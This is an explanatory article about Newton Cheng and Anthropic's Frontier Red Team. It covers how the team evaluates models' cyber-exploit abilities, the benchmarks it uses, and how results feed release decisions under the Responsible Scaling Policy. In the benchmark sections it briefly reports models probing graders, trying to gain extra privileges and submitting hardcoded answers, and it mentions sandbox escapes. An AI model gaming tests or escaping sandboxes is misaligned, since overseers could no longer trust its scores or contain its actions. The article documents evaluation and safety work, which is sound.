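# Newton Cheng on the role of frontier red teaming in AI lab safety

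## Newton Cheng and the purpose of the Frontier Red Team

Newton Cheng is a researcher at Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude models, and the cyber lead of its Frontier Red Team. The team tests the company's most capable models for abilities that affect security and public safety, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. According to *Newton Cheng*, his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he leads the team's work on cyber misuse and is interested in threat modelling for cyber risks, more realistic evaluations of models' cyber abilities, and the science of capability evaluation. A threat model describes who could do what harm with a model, and by what steps. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it will do when an ordinary user asks.

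### Red teaming and what "frontier" adds

In ordinary security work, a red team tries to break into its own organisation, with permission, so that the organisation can fix weaknesses before a real attacker finds them. AI companies borrowed the term for adversarial testing of models, where it often means trying to make a model misbehave, for instance by coaxing it into giving instructions its developer trained it to withhold.

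Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team, told Goldman (2025) in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* that a traditional red team protects an organisation from outsiders, while his is there to protect society from the company's own products. The team wants to know what a model could do for someone who meant harm, and what next year's models will be able to do that this year's cannot. Testers treat this separately from whether the model would normally refuse, since refusals can fail, so they often remove the safeguards before they begin.

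Anthropic described the method in July 2023 in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*. Specialists with decades of experience first define the threat model, which specifies what information is dangerous, how someone would combine it, and how accurate and frequent a language model's answers must be to matter. One alarming answer is rarely enough, because causing harm usually requires combining many correct pieces of information. The specialists and experts on language models then spend 100 hours or more working with the model to find out what information it can provide. Finally, they turn their findings into automated tests that the company can run again on the next model.

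The trial project was in biology. Over six months, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours questioning an Anthropic model through a secure interface without the monitoring used on the public version. They found that the model sometimes gave detailed, accurate answers at an expert's level, though rarely in most areas, and that larger models did better. Anthropic judged that the model would give a would-be attacker only a little help, but that this help was growing fast and could pose a serious risk within two to three years if nobody acted. It also reported that changes in training and filters on the model's output reduced the danger. The company withheld the details because it considered them too sensitive to publish, so outside readers have to take its claims about the risk and the safeguards largely on trust.

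Anthropic then wanted to run one experiment comparing a model with a search engine, to measure how much faster the model gets someone to a harmful result than the tools they already have. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reports a version of this. In small controlled studies, novices wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Those with Claude seemed to do better, but even the best of their plans contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. The studies measured how much further a beginner got with Claude and where the plans still failed, whereas a test of misbehaviour would have recorded whether Claude answered.

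### Vulnerabilities, exploits and practice targets

Cheng's field distinguishes between vulnerabilities, proofs-of-concept and exploits. A vulnerability is a software flaw that could let someone do what they have no permission to do. An exploit is a working method that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. A proof-of-concept falls between the two and is often just an input that makes the program crash. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a proof-of-concept shows that someone can reach or reproduce a bug, but not that an attacker could do any harm with it.

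A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, while an N-day is one they have disclosed and patched but which is still open on systems that nobody has updated. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a post that Cheng co-signed, argues that N-days are in some ways more dangerous, because an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the program before and after the patch. That used to be slow, specialised work. The WannaCry attack of 2017 happened 59 days after the patch for the flaw it exploited, and defenders came to rely on delays of that sort.

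Testers also need somewhere safe to practise. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the player breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where testers can stage a multi-step attack, from scouting the network to moving between machines. Anthropic has used ranges of about 50 machines in its work with specialists at Carnegie Mellon University.

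### The team since 2022

Goldman dates the team to 2022 and counts Graham among its founders. Anthropic's pages suggest that it became a team later. In the July 2023 post, the company was still building the team and inviting applications. Afterwards, in *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, it wrote that a former UK government official was launching a new research team for this work. That description fits Graham, who spent two years advising the British prime minister on science and technology. Perhaps the work began in 2022 and the team formed later.

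The team has stayed small. Sam Schechner profiled it for the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2024, when it had grown to 11 people, according to a summary in the newsletter Ben's Bites. Goldman reported about 15 in September 2025, including a bioengineering specialist and three physicists. The nearest figure for 2026 is an upper limit of about 30 people, which The Decoder reported in *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* for the whole Anthropic Institute, an in-house research body that absorbed the Frontier Red Team and two other groups.

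In 2026 Anthropic moved the team from its policy division into the Institute. In 2025 the team had been under Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, in the policy division, while the company's other safety and security teams came under the technical leadership. OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep their equivalents closer to technical security and research. Anthropic's advert *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, online in March 2026, still described the team as "within Anthropic's Policy organization". The Institute, which Clark runs as Head of Public Benefit, also includes researchers who study AI's effects on society and the economy. Public Policy, which pursues the company's positions on subjects such as export controls, got its own head. Graham was still leading the team in July 2026, when he called for industry-wide safety standards (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic calls for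 industry-wide AI safety standards*).

The list of subjects has changed too. In 2025, Anthropic listed them on the team's blog as cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. The last category was loose, covering both a project in which Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month and one in which staff tried to operate a robot dog with its help. On the team's current page, Anthropic lists cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. "National security" may well include biology, so the team has not necessarily dropped it, but the emphasis has changed. The stated focus in the 2026 advert was self-improving and highly autonomous systems, especially ones with "cyberphysical" abilities, meaning abilities that extend from computers to machinery.

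### What the team is for

Anthropic now describes the team's mission as "producing evidence of emerging risks and prototyping defenses against them". The work on defenses is newer. In 2023 the company wrote mostly about finding risks and making its own models safer, but the team has since taken on work for people who defend other systems. *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to emulate attacks on a simulated water treatment plant so that operators could find weak points before an attacker did. The post on N-days ends with advice to defenders, chiefly to install patches faster.

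The team's oldest purpose is early warning. If a test shows an ability emerging, the company and others have time to prepare before the risk becomes acute. In its 2025 progress report, Anthropic added a commercial reason, that the work "helps us move faster, not slower". A company that has written its tests and danger thresholds in advance can continue with confidence until it reaches a threshold. This is a reasonable case for planning ahead, and it also means Anthropic was presenting the team, from early on, as a way to keep developing models as well as a possible reason to stop.

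The team also advises on releases. In a 2025 advert, *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)*, Anthropic told applicants that their code "determines whether models with unprecedented capabilities get released". In the same advert, it also described the job as contributing to reports that "inform" release decisions. This much weaker description is probably more accurate, since a team that informs a decision can be overruled.

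Another purpose of the team is to provide evidence to governments and the public. Clark told Goldman that this evidence is meant to guide both company decisions and public debate, and that putting the team under policy was a "very intentional decision". He also said that Anthropic's forecast to the White House, that very powerful systems would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027, came directly from the team's unpublished tests.

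Giving all this work to one group is practical, partly because the same experiment often serves every purpose. When the team measures how quickly a model turns a patch into an exploit, the result is evidence of the model's danger, informs the decision on its release, and indicates how soon others need to install the patch. Few people outside the company can take this measurement, because only the developer has the model before launch and can switch off its safeguards. Skill at attack also carries over to defence, and the sample projects in the 2026 advert include simulations in which AI defenders compete against AI attackers.

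### The conflict of interest

Under this arrangement, Anthropic pays the people who judge whether its products are dangerous and decides how much of their judgement to publish. Its incentives are mixed, because a finding of danger can cost the company a launch but also advertises how powerful the model is and makes the company look responsible. Jen Weedon, who studies AI red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that the team's place under policy probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington and showed how "security and safety talk doubles as strategy". Clark answered that the team's main purpose is insight into safety, though he expected its work to lead eventually to a far larger market for AI.

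The charge came back in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it at first gave only to selected organisations because of its cyber abilities. R&D World reported that the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a "PR play" and noted that a security firm, Aisle, had used older, cheaper, public models to replicate the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview found. Aisle's result is evidence against any claim that only Mythos Preview could find such flaws, but it does not settle the matter, because Cheng and colleagues wrote that they had worried most about the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into exploits and chain them into complete attacks. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, worried instead that a private company now held powerful zero-day exploits for almost every well-known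 software project, a concern that becomes more serious the more accurate the team's findings are.

Anthropic saw part of the problem early, and in the 2023 post it called for new, impartial third parties to carry out national security evaluations. Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, thought the test of the company's seriousness was whether it would put its business interests second when its own policy team raised a legitimate concern. He told Goldman in 2025 that nobody could yet know. The sums at stake have grown since then. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

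### What Cheng himself has said

Nearly all of the statements of purpose above are Anthropic's, Clark's or Graham's. Cheng has given few interviews, and the best known are from the Mythos Preview launch. He told Hayden Field of The Verge, for *A new Anthropic model found security problems*, that the model should give defenders a "head start" against adversaries. This was the idea behind Project Glasswing, through which the selected organisations used Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. He also described the project's funding of up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source foundations. He declined to give examples of what the model had found beyond those the company had published, or to say whom in government Anthropic had briefed. He also spoke to VentureBeat about the damage such models could do.

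The rest is joint work. Cheng is the first of five authors on the May 2026 post about exploits. He is one of eight on the N-day post, where every name after the first is in alphabetical order, so his position doesn't show how much he contributed. He put his name to the views in both posts, but they are weaker evidence of his own thinking than an interview would be. Neither post covers how the team's advice reaches Anthropic's management, or what happens when the team and management disagree.

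The May post comes close to stating what his part of the team is for. Cheng and colleagues argue that the consequences of misjudging a model become more serious as models become more capable, so the field needs harder and more realistic tests, built by subject experts and open to public use. They add that better measurement is "necessary but not sufficient for responsible deployment".

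## How the team tests a model's cyber abilities before release

The team begins a cyber assessment with a threat model. It then chooses tasks to represent the threat, tries to get the AI model's best performance on them, scores the attempts, and judges what the scores would mean for a real attacker.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview, divides the cyber threat from models into two tiers. (A system card is the report on test results and risks that a developer publishes with a model.) A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known methods of attack, but a large operation still needs people to succeed. A Tier 2 model can carry out whole operations on its own, develop new offensive methods and adapt to keep its access. Testers cannot stage a Tier 2 operation against real targets, so they test parts of one separately, such as finding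 a flaw, turning it into an exploit, or moving between machines on a cyber range.

The next step is elicitation, in which testers use prompts, tools and a computing budget to bring out the model's best performance, which can reverse a result. In its March 2025 progress report, Anthropic wrote that its models could not complete an attack on a cyber range by themselves. With Incalmo, a set of software tools for this kind of task, the models replicated an attack similar to a known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency.

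The team scores tests automatically where possible, for example by checking whether a program crashed or whether the model retrieved a secret it could have read only by breaking in. The last step, assigning the model to a tier, requires judgement. In September 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1. The company said the model was getting closer to Tier 2 because it was completing more tasks autonomously, but that it had "yet to see novel offensive capability".

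### From puzzles to zero-days

The early tests were mostly capture-the-flag challenges. Anthropic reported that in less than a year, Claude went from solving under a quarter of Intercode, a set of puzzles from high-school competitions, to solving nearly all of it. On Cybench, another public set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the challenges within five attempts, compared with about 5% for the company's best model a year earlier. The answers to public puzzles may be in a model's training data, so Anthropic also wrote new puzzles to check that the improvement was real.

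Competitions for people were a better safeguard against memorised answers, because the organisers write new challenges for each event. They also let the team compare Claude with students and professionals. The team entered Claude in seven in 2025, and Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reports uneven results. Claude came 297th of 10,460 teams in PicoCTF, an event for high-school students. In a HackTheBox contest between AI agents and people, it solved 19 of 20 challenges but finished 30th of 161, partly because the researcher in charge started it 32 minutes late. In a contest that Airbnb held for technology companies, it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and fell to 39th. It solved nothing at PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest events.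 It also came 10th of 28 and 6th of 9 in two contests in which teams defend a network against live attackers, though in the first the attackers went easier on it than on the human teams.

The competitions also exposed problems with elicitation. In PicoCTF, Claude's score rose most slowly while a researcher copied challenges into a chat window by hand, and much faster once Claude had Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools. In one defensive contest, Claude could never log on to one server because it showed every visitor an animated aquarium. The pictures of fish filled the model's working memory until it lost track of its task.

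By the spring of 2026, models scored so high on the older benchmarks that the results no longer distinguished between them, a problem known as saturation. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model "mostly saturates" the benchmarks they had relied on. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, an independent analysis by Epoch AI, describes the resulting confusion, in which near-maximum scores made it hard to see that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

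The team turned to zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, in real software because a model that finds one cannot be remembering a published answer. Memorization was a practical concern because Mythos Preview had referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases when the team asked it to exploit known flaws in Linux.

The first large search used Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, including Cheng, gave the model the latest versions of open-source projects and standard debugging tools, but no instructions on how to use the tools. They looked for memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not, because standard tools can confirm such errors. Claude removed duplicates and ranked the crashes, and human researchers validated each flaw before reporting it. They had validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities by the time they published.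 This total is good evidence that the model finds real flaws, but it is hard to use as a measure of the model's ability, because it depends on how long the team searched and nobody knows how many flaws the projects contain.

The search with Mythos Preview in April used a similar set-up. The team essentially asked the model to find a vulnerability, with separate copies working on different files and a final copy filtering out trivial reports. Professional contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, if this rate held, they had found more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. Outsiders could check very little of this, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and the team withheld the details of the rest. The team published cryptographic hashes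 of some reports so that it can show later that it had them in April.

To compare models, the team also ran two repeatable tests of its own. In the first, models tried to exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. They attacked a program that imitates part of Firefox but lacks the browser's process sandbox, which stops an attacker who controls one component from reaching the rest of the computer. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In the second test, models attacked about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs, and the team graded the worst crash on each from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once. Mythos Preview reached level 5, full control of what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

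### The May 2026 measurements

These tests were Anthropic's own. When the company announced Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure the model, but two appeared within weeks. The May 2026 post with Cheng as first author gives results on both, and on a third benchmark that Anthropic helped build.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests whether models can exploit 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8, with its normal defences on, and the patch that fixes the flaw. It then has 300 turns to build an exploit, and each turn consists of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. The benchmark limits turns because a limit on cost would penalise expensive models and a limit on time would penalise those on slow servers. Most earlier benchmarks counted a crash as success, but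 ExploitBench records 16 capabilities in five tiers, of which tier 1 is the hardest. The table shows on how many flaws three of the models reached each stage in the main version of the test, taking the best of three attempts.

| Tier | What the model has to show | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | It can reach the patched code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 4 | It can trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
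| 3 | It can control memory inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| 2 | It can get outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | It can run code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Cheng and colleagues give a higher figure for the last row, 21 of 41, because they combined the results of the main version with those of a second one, in which the software prompts the model to continue if it stops early. Mythos Preview managed 16 in the second version alone, so the prompting helped on some flaws but not others.

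A model could cheat on the test by printing the expected answer or copying a memory address it had seen once. Lee and Brumley therefore set random secrets, rearrange memory and give credit for these harder capabilities only if the exploit works in three separate rounds. No person or AI model judges the result. In the main runs, the grader gave no credit to 429 submissions containing fixed addresses, and an audit found 19 cases of models probing the grader or trying to gain extra privileges. Lee and Brumley's design also stops a model from simply repeating a published exploit, though they do not claim to have ruled out memorisation entirely.

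The bottom tier is almost meaningless because the supplied patch shows the model where the flaw is. At the top end, the test stops once the exploit works on a known version of V8. A real attacker may not know the target's exact version and has to get past security software, so Lee and Brumley warn against reading the scores as a rate of successful attacks. Anthropic ran the Claude models and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. They found one exploit that used an approach Lee had once discussed privately with another specialist and rejected as too complex. A single case cannot establish how inventive the model is, but it is more direct evidence about the "novel" part of Tier 2 than the scores are.

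*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers far more software in less detail. It includes 898 flaws, with 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw, and must break in and retrieve a secret that changes each run. An AI judge then reads the record of the attempt to check that the model used the flaw it was given.

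With two hours per task and the defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Models often got in through a flaw other than the intended one. Counting those cases, the totals are 226, 210 and 36, which puts GPT-5.5 close behind Mythos Preview. This second count is arguably the better measure of danger, because an attacker would not care which flaw worked.

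Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with standard defences on. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of its 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120, and Opus 4.6 on none. The original success counts overstate what the models could do to a well-configured system, but the time limit causes the counts to understate the models' abilities. In six-hour runs, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well beyond the second hour. Some of the flaws may also be impossible to exploit, so nobody knows the highest possible score.

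Anthropic ran the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview trials itself and checked the results less rigorously, with Claude as the only judge. For other companies' models, one judge from OpenAI and one from Anthropic assessed each success, and people settled any disagreement. When Claude was compared with human experts on 58 sample cases, it made two mistakes, both times accepting an exploit that had used the wrong flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong, which hardly matters. The prompts are a bigger concern. Cheng and colleagues wrote that all models ran with identical prompts, but according to Wang and colleagues, Mythos Preview had an extra file of adjusted instructions. This could account for some of its lead over GPT-5.5, though probably not for its tenfold lead over Opus 4.6.

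The third benchmark, SCONE-bench, comes from Anthropic, its fellows programme and MATS. It covers smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. The model has to find the flaw as well as exploit it, and its score is the money it takes in a simulation. To exclude memorised answers, the team used 12 real exploits that came to light after 1 January 2026, later than any tested model's training data. Given eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. Cheng and colleagues attribute the lead largely to Mythos Preview being the only model to exploit all 12. With so few cases, one or two contracts that hold a lot of money can change the total considerably. Anthropic ran this test itself and published the software and cases so that others could repeat it.

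### From patch to exploit

In the June 2026 N-day study, which Cheng co-signed, Xiao and colleagues asked how far models can speed up and automate turning a published patch into an exploit.

They began with Firefox because it is close to the best case for defenders. It updates itself, and the patches in the study were released to users a median of 19 days after becoming public. The models received 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the test code that would have revealed the flaw, and had no internet access. A crash counted only if it affected the unpatched version and not the patched one, and an exploit had to retrieve a random secret from a file the engine should not be able to read.

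Mythos Preview produced a valid crash for 14 of the 18 patches and a working exploit for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour and the last about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, the strongest public Claude model in the study, produced 11 crashes and two exploits. The team measured reliability by running 50 trials on each flaw. Mythos Preview produced the crash in every trial for seven flaws, and Opus 4.8 did so for one.

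Windows was a harder target because Microsoft does not publish its source code. The 21 patches in this part fixed flaws that let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine, and all came out after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws and built complete exploits for eight, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. No other model completed one. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 flaws, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those. To guard against cheating, the team rebuilt each submission and ran it on a fresh machine, and an AI grader checked that it had used the right flaw.

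Both parts leave out much of a real attack. The Firefox tests ran on the JavaScript engine alone, and the Windows exploits assume that the attacker already has an account on the machine. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. They still conclude that a lone operator without specialised expertise can turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. This goes beyond their results. The model failed to exploit more than half of the patches in each set, and the Firefox exploits took up to 12 hours. Experts built the test environment, and the study included no novices.

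### Scores since the summer

In May, Cheng and colleagues called for harder public benchmarks that cover more kinds of flaw, more targets and more stages of an attack. One of their examples was ExploitBench. In June, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported ExploitBench scores of 69% for Mythos Preview and 78% for its successor, Mythos 5. In September, about four months after the call for harder benchmarks, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 100% for that model, which left the benchmark no room to measure further improvement.

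According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary account, OpenAI rebuilt the test with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and Astra's score fell to 39.0%. The score may have fallen because the newer flaws are harder, or because the model had learned from public write-ups of the old ones. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to the same account, so that test can still distinguish between models.

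Anthropic's tests are also becoming outdated. By September it had dropped CyberGym, an older benchmark for reproducing known flaws, because it was saturated. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts in its Firefox 147 test. In the test on open-source programs, Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 each found flaws in about 80% of trials but took full control of 17, 13 and 4 targets respectively, so the test still distinguishes models by their ability to exploit flaws. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 achieved full code execution in 222 of 410 runs. ExploitGym now has 869 tasks, and Anthropic has the model under test judge its own exploits, which makes those scores harder to trust than the original ones.

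Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported in November that Mythos 5.2 was better than earlier versions at finding vulnerabilities. Other developers are catching up with Mythos Preview. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, reported Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came close to Mythos Preview in exploit tests and had safeguards that were easy to bypass. In May, the earlier GLM-5.1 had solved four of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym.

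## How test results reach release decisions

Anthropic's main rules for acting on test results are in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on assessing and managing catastrophic risks from its models. The company adopted it in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. The February 2026 revision greatly reduced what the policy requires Anthropic to do after a dangerous result.

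### From thresholds to Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the early form of this process. The company would name "Red Line Capabilities", abilities too dangerous for its existing safeguards, and test its models for them. If it couldn't show that a model lacked these abilities, it would act as if the model had them. It would then apply the stricter security and safety measures of the ASL-3 standard, and if necessary pause training or release until those measures were ready.

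Early in this process, the Frontier Red Team worked with Anthropic's Alignment Science team to consult experts on which abilities would call for the stricter measures. It also helped build the tests. Anthropic ran these tests before release on any frontier model trained with four times the computing power of the last one tested, and it retested its most capable model every three months.

Version 2, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, but no longer required Anthropic to use tests specified in advance. Instead, Anthropic had to argue that a model was far enough from a danger threshold. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand.

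Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, dropped the unconditional commitment and separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The thresholds remain, but the most demanding measures are now recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead in building a model that can automate AI research and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained.

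The new version also requires two kinds of document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic will grade itself on them in public, but they are "not hard commitments". A Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains how dangerous the models are, what protections are in place, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside review of these reports. For now it must arrange a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, asks for one, or if a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

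### Who decides

Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, and colleagues criticise the draft. The report then goes to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release, then inform the board and the Trust. The board and the Trust must approve a report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose much of the risk anyway.

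New models often come out between Risk Reports. If one is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic has to publish an analysis of how the model changes the risks, usually in the system card.

The red team informs these decisions with its threat models and test results, but the policy gives it no vote or veto.

### What the policy requires for cyber ability

In May 2024, Anthropic was testing models before release for cyber ability, the ability to help make weapons, and the ability to act autonomously. It did not say what cyber result would cross a red line. The policy's change log for version 2 records new thresholds for weapons and AI research, but none for cyber.

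Version 3.4 has four thresholds. Two cover help with producing chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for new kinds. The other two cover automated research and misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. Cyber ability has no threshold of its own. In the first Risk Report, published in February 2026, Anthropic chose to focus on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks".

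Cyber attacks can still enter the analysis indirectly. Once a model can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that its developer show that no user will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, including through hacking. But research ability triggers this recommendation, so a model could get a perfect score on every exploit test without crossing any RSP threshold. The RSP does not oblige Anthropic to delay or restrict a model because of a cyber result alone.

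The law may require more, and Anthropic deals with its legal duties in separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. For those duties, it counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. A cyber attack could plausibly do either.

### The decision on Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under version 3. Early signs in training suggested it would be unusually capable, so for the first time the company held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. An early version became available inside the company on 24 February 2026, the day the new policy took effect.

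The red team then found that the model could on its own discover and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

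Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone with filters to block misuse. Its system card describes monitors that sort requests into three groups: prohibited uses, such as writing computer worms; high-risk work that can be legitimate, such as developing exploits; and common work with some potential for harm, such as looking for vulnerabilities. For general releases, the company planned to block the first group and most of the second. But it thought its safeguards needed more work, and wanted to try new ones on a less dangerous Opus model first. It could also have kept Mythos Preview to itself, but then the model would have helped defenders only through the flaws that Anthropic's own staff had time to report.

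It chose to give the model to selected organisations on condition that they use it only for cybersecurity. The monitors tracked these users' activity but did not block it, because defenders often need to do the same things as attackers.

Anthropic made this decision separately from the RSP. A footnote in the system card states that it "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The card's assessment under the RSP found that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if everyone had the model. ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that examined the August 2026 Risk Report for its cyber content, says offensive capability drove the creation of a "release gate". That description is fair, but the RSP has no such gate, and the red team's findings changed the release because Anthropic's leaders chose to act on them.

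### Cheng's account

Cheng gave his public explanation to VentureBeat in April 2026. Fast Company Middle East's *Did Anthropic just soft-launch the scariest AI model yet?* quotes him as saying in that interview that the "fallout–for economies, public safety, and national security–could be severe". Shaon (2026), in *Anthropic locked down its most powerful AI Model over cybersecurity fears*, gives a longer version, in which Cheng says that, because of the model's cyber abilities, Anthropic does not plan to make it generally available. He adds that such abilities will soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. His warning is therefore about what happens when others have models like this, which Anthropic could not prevent by withholding its own. On this argument, limited access gives defenders time to fix flaws, and its value depends on how many they fix before the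 abilities spread.

Cheng's sentences about the spread of these abilities and the fallout appear word for word in Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing, so he was probably giving a prepared statement. The statement is good evidence of the position he defended in public, but not of what he advised before the decision.

Graham, the team's leader, told Axios that Mythos was "extremely autonomous" and had the skills of an advanced security researcher (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). Axios also reported that OpenAI was preparing a similar model for a small set of companies.

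### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic started with 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Once the free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (small pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

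The programme found many flaws, but Anthropic (2026) wrote in October, in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". A flaw stays dangerous until someone checks it, writes a patch and installs the patch, and many open-source projects have few people to do this. The Cyber Mission offers those projects free security scans and sends engineers to help defend critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

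### Later releases

By the time Anthropic wrote this, it had made similar abilities widely available. On 28 May, about seven weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it said all customers would get models with comparable cyber abilities within weeks. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company citing "swift progress" on safeguards.

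In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and kept the strongest version, Mythos 5, for vetted defenders. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* explains that, as a safeguard, separate AI systems check each request for signs of hacking, work on biological or chemical weapons, or attempts to copy the model. If one detects a problem, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic made these checks cautious so that it could release the model sooner, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests. It said they affected under 5% of sessions.

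Anthropic now believed that it could control how people used the models, although they were no less dangerous than in April. The decision to release them therefore depended on how well the filters worked. The exploit tests in the posts Cheng signed do not measure how hard it is to get past those filters.

The US government then limited access to Fable. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the restriction was a "very blunt instrument" that would put people off relying on American companies. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In October, Anthropic expanded its programme for verified security professionals, who can now apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models. It also moved the Glasswing members into the programme.

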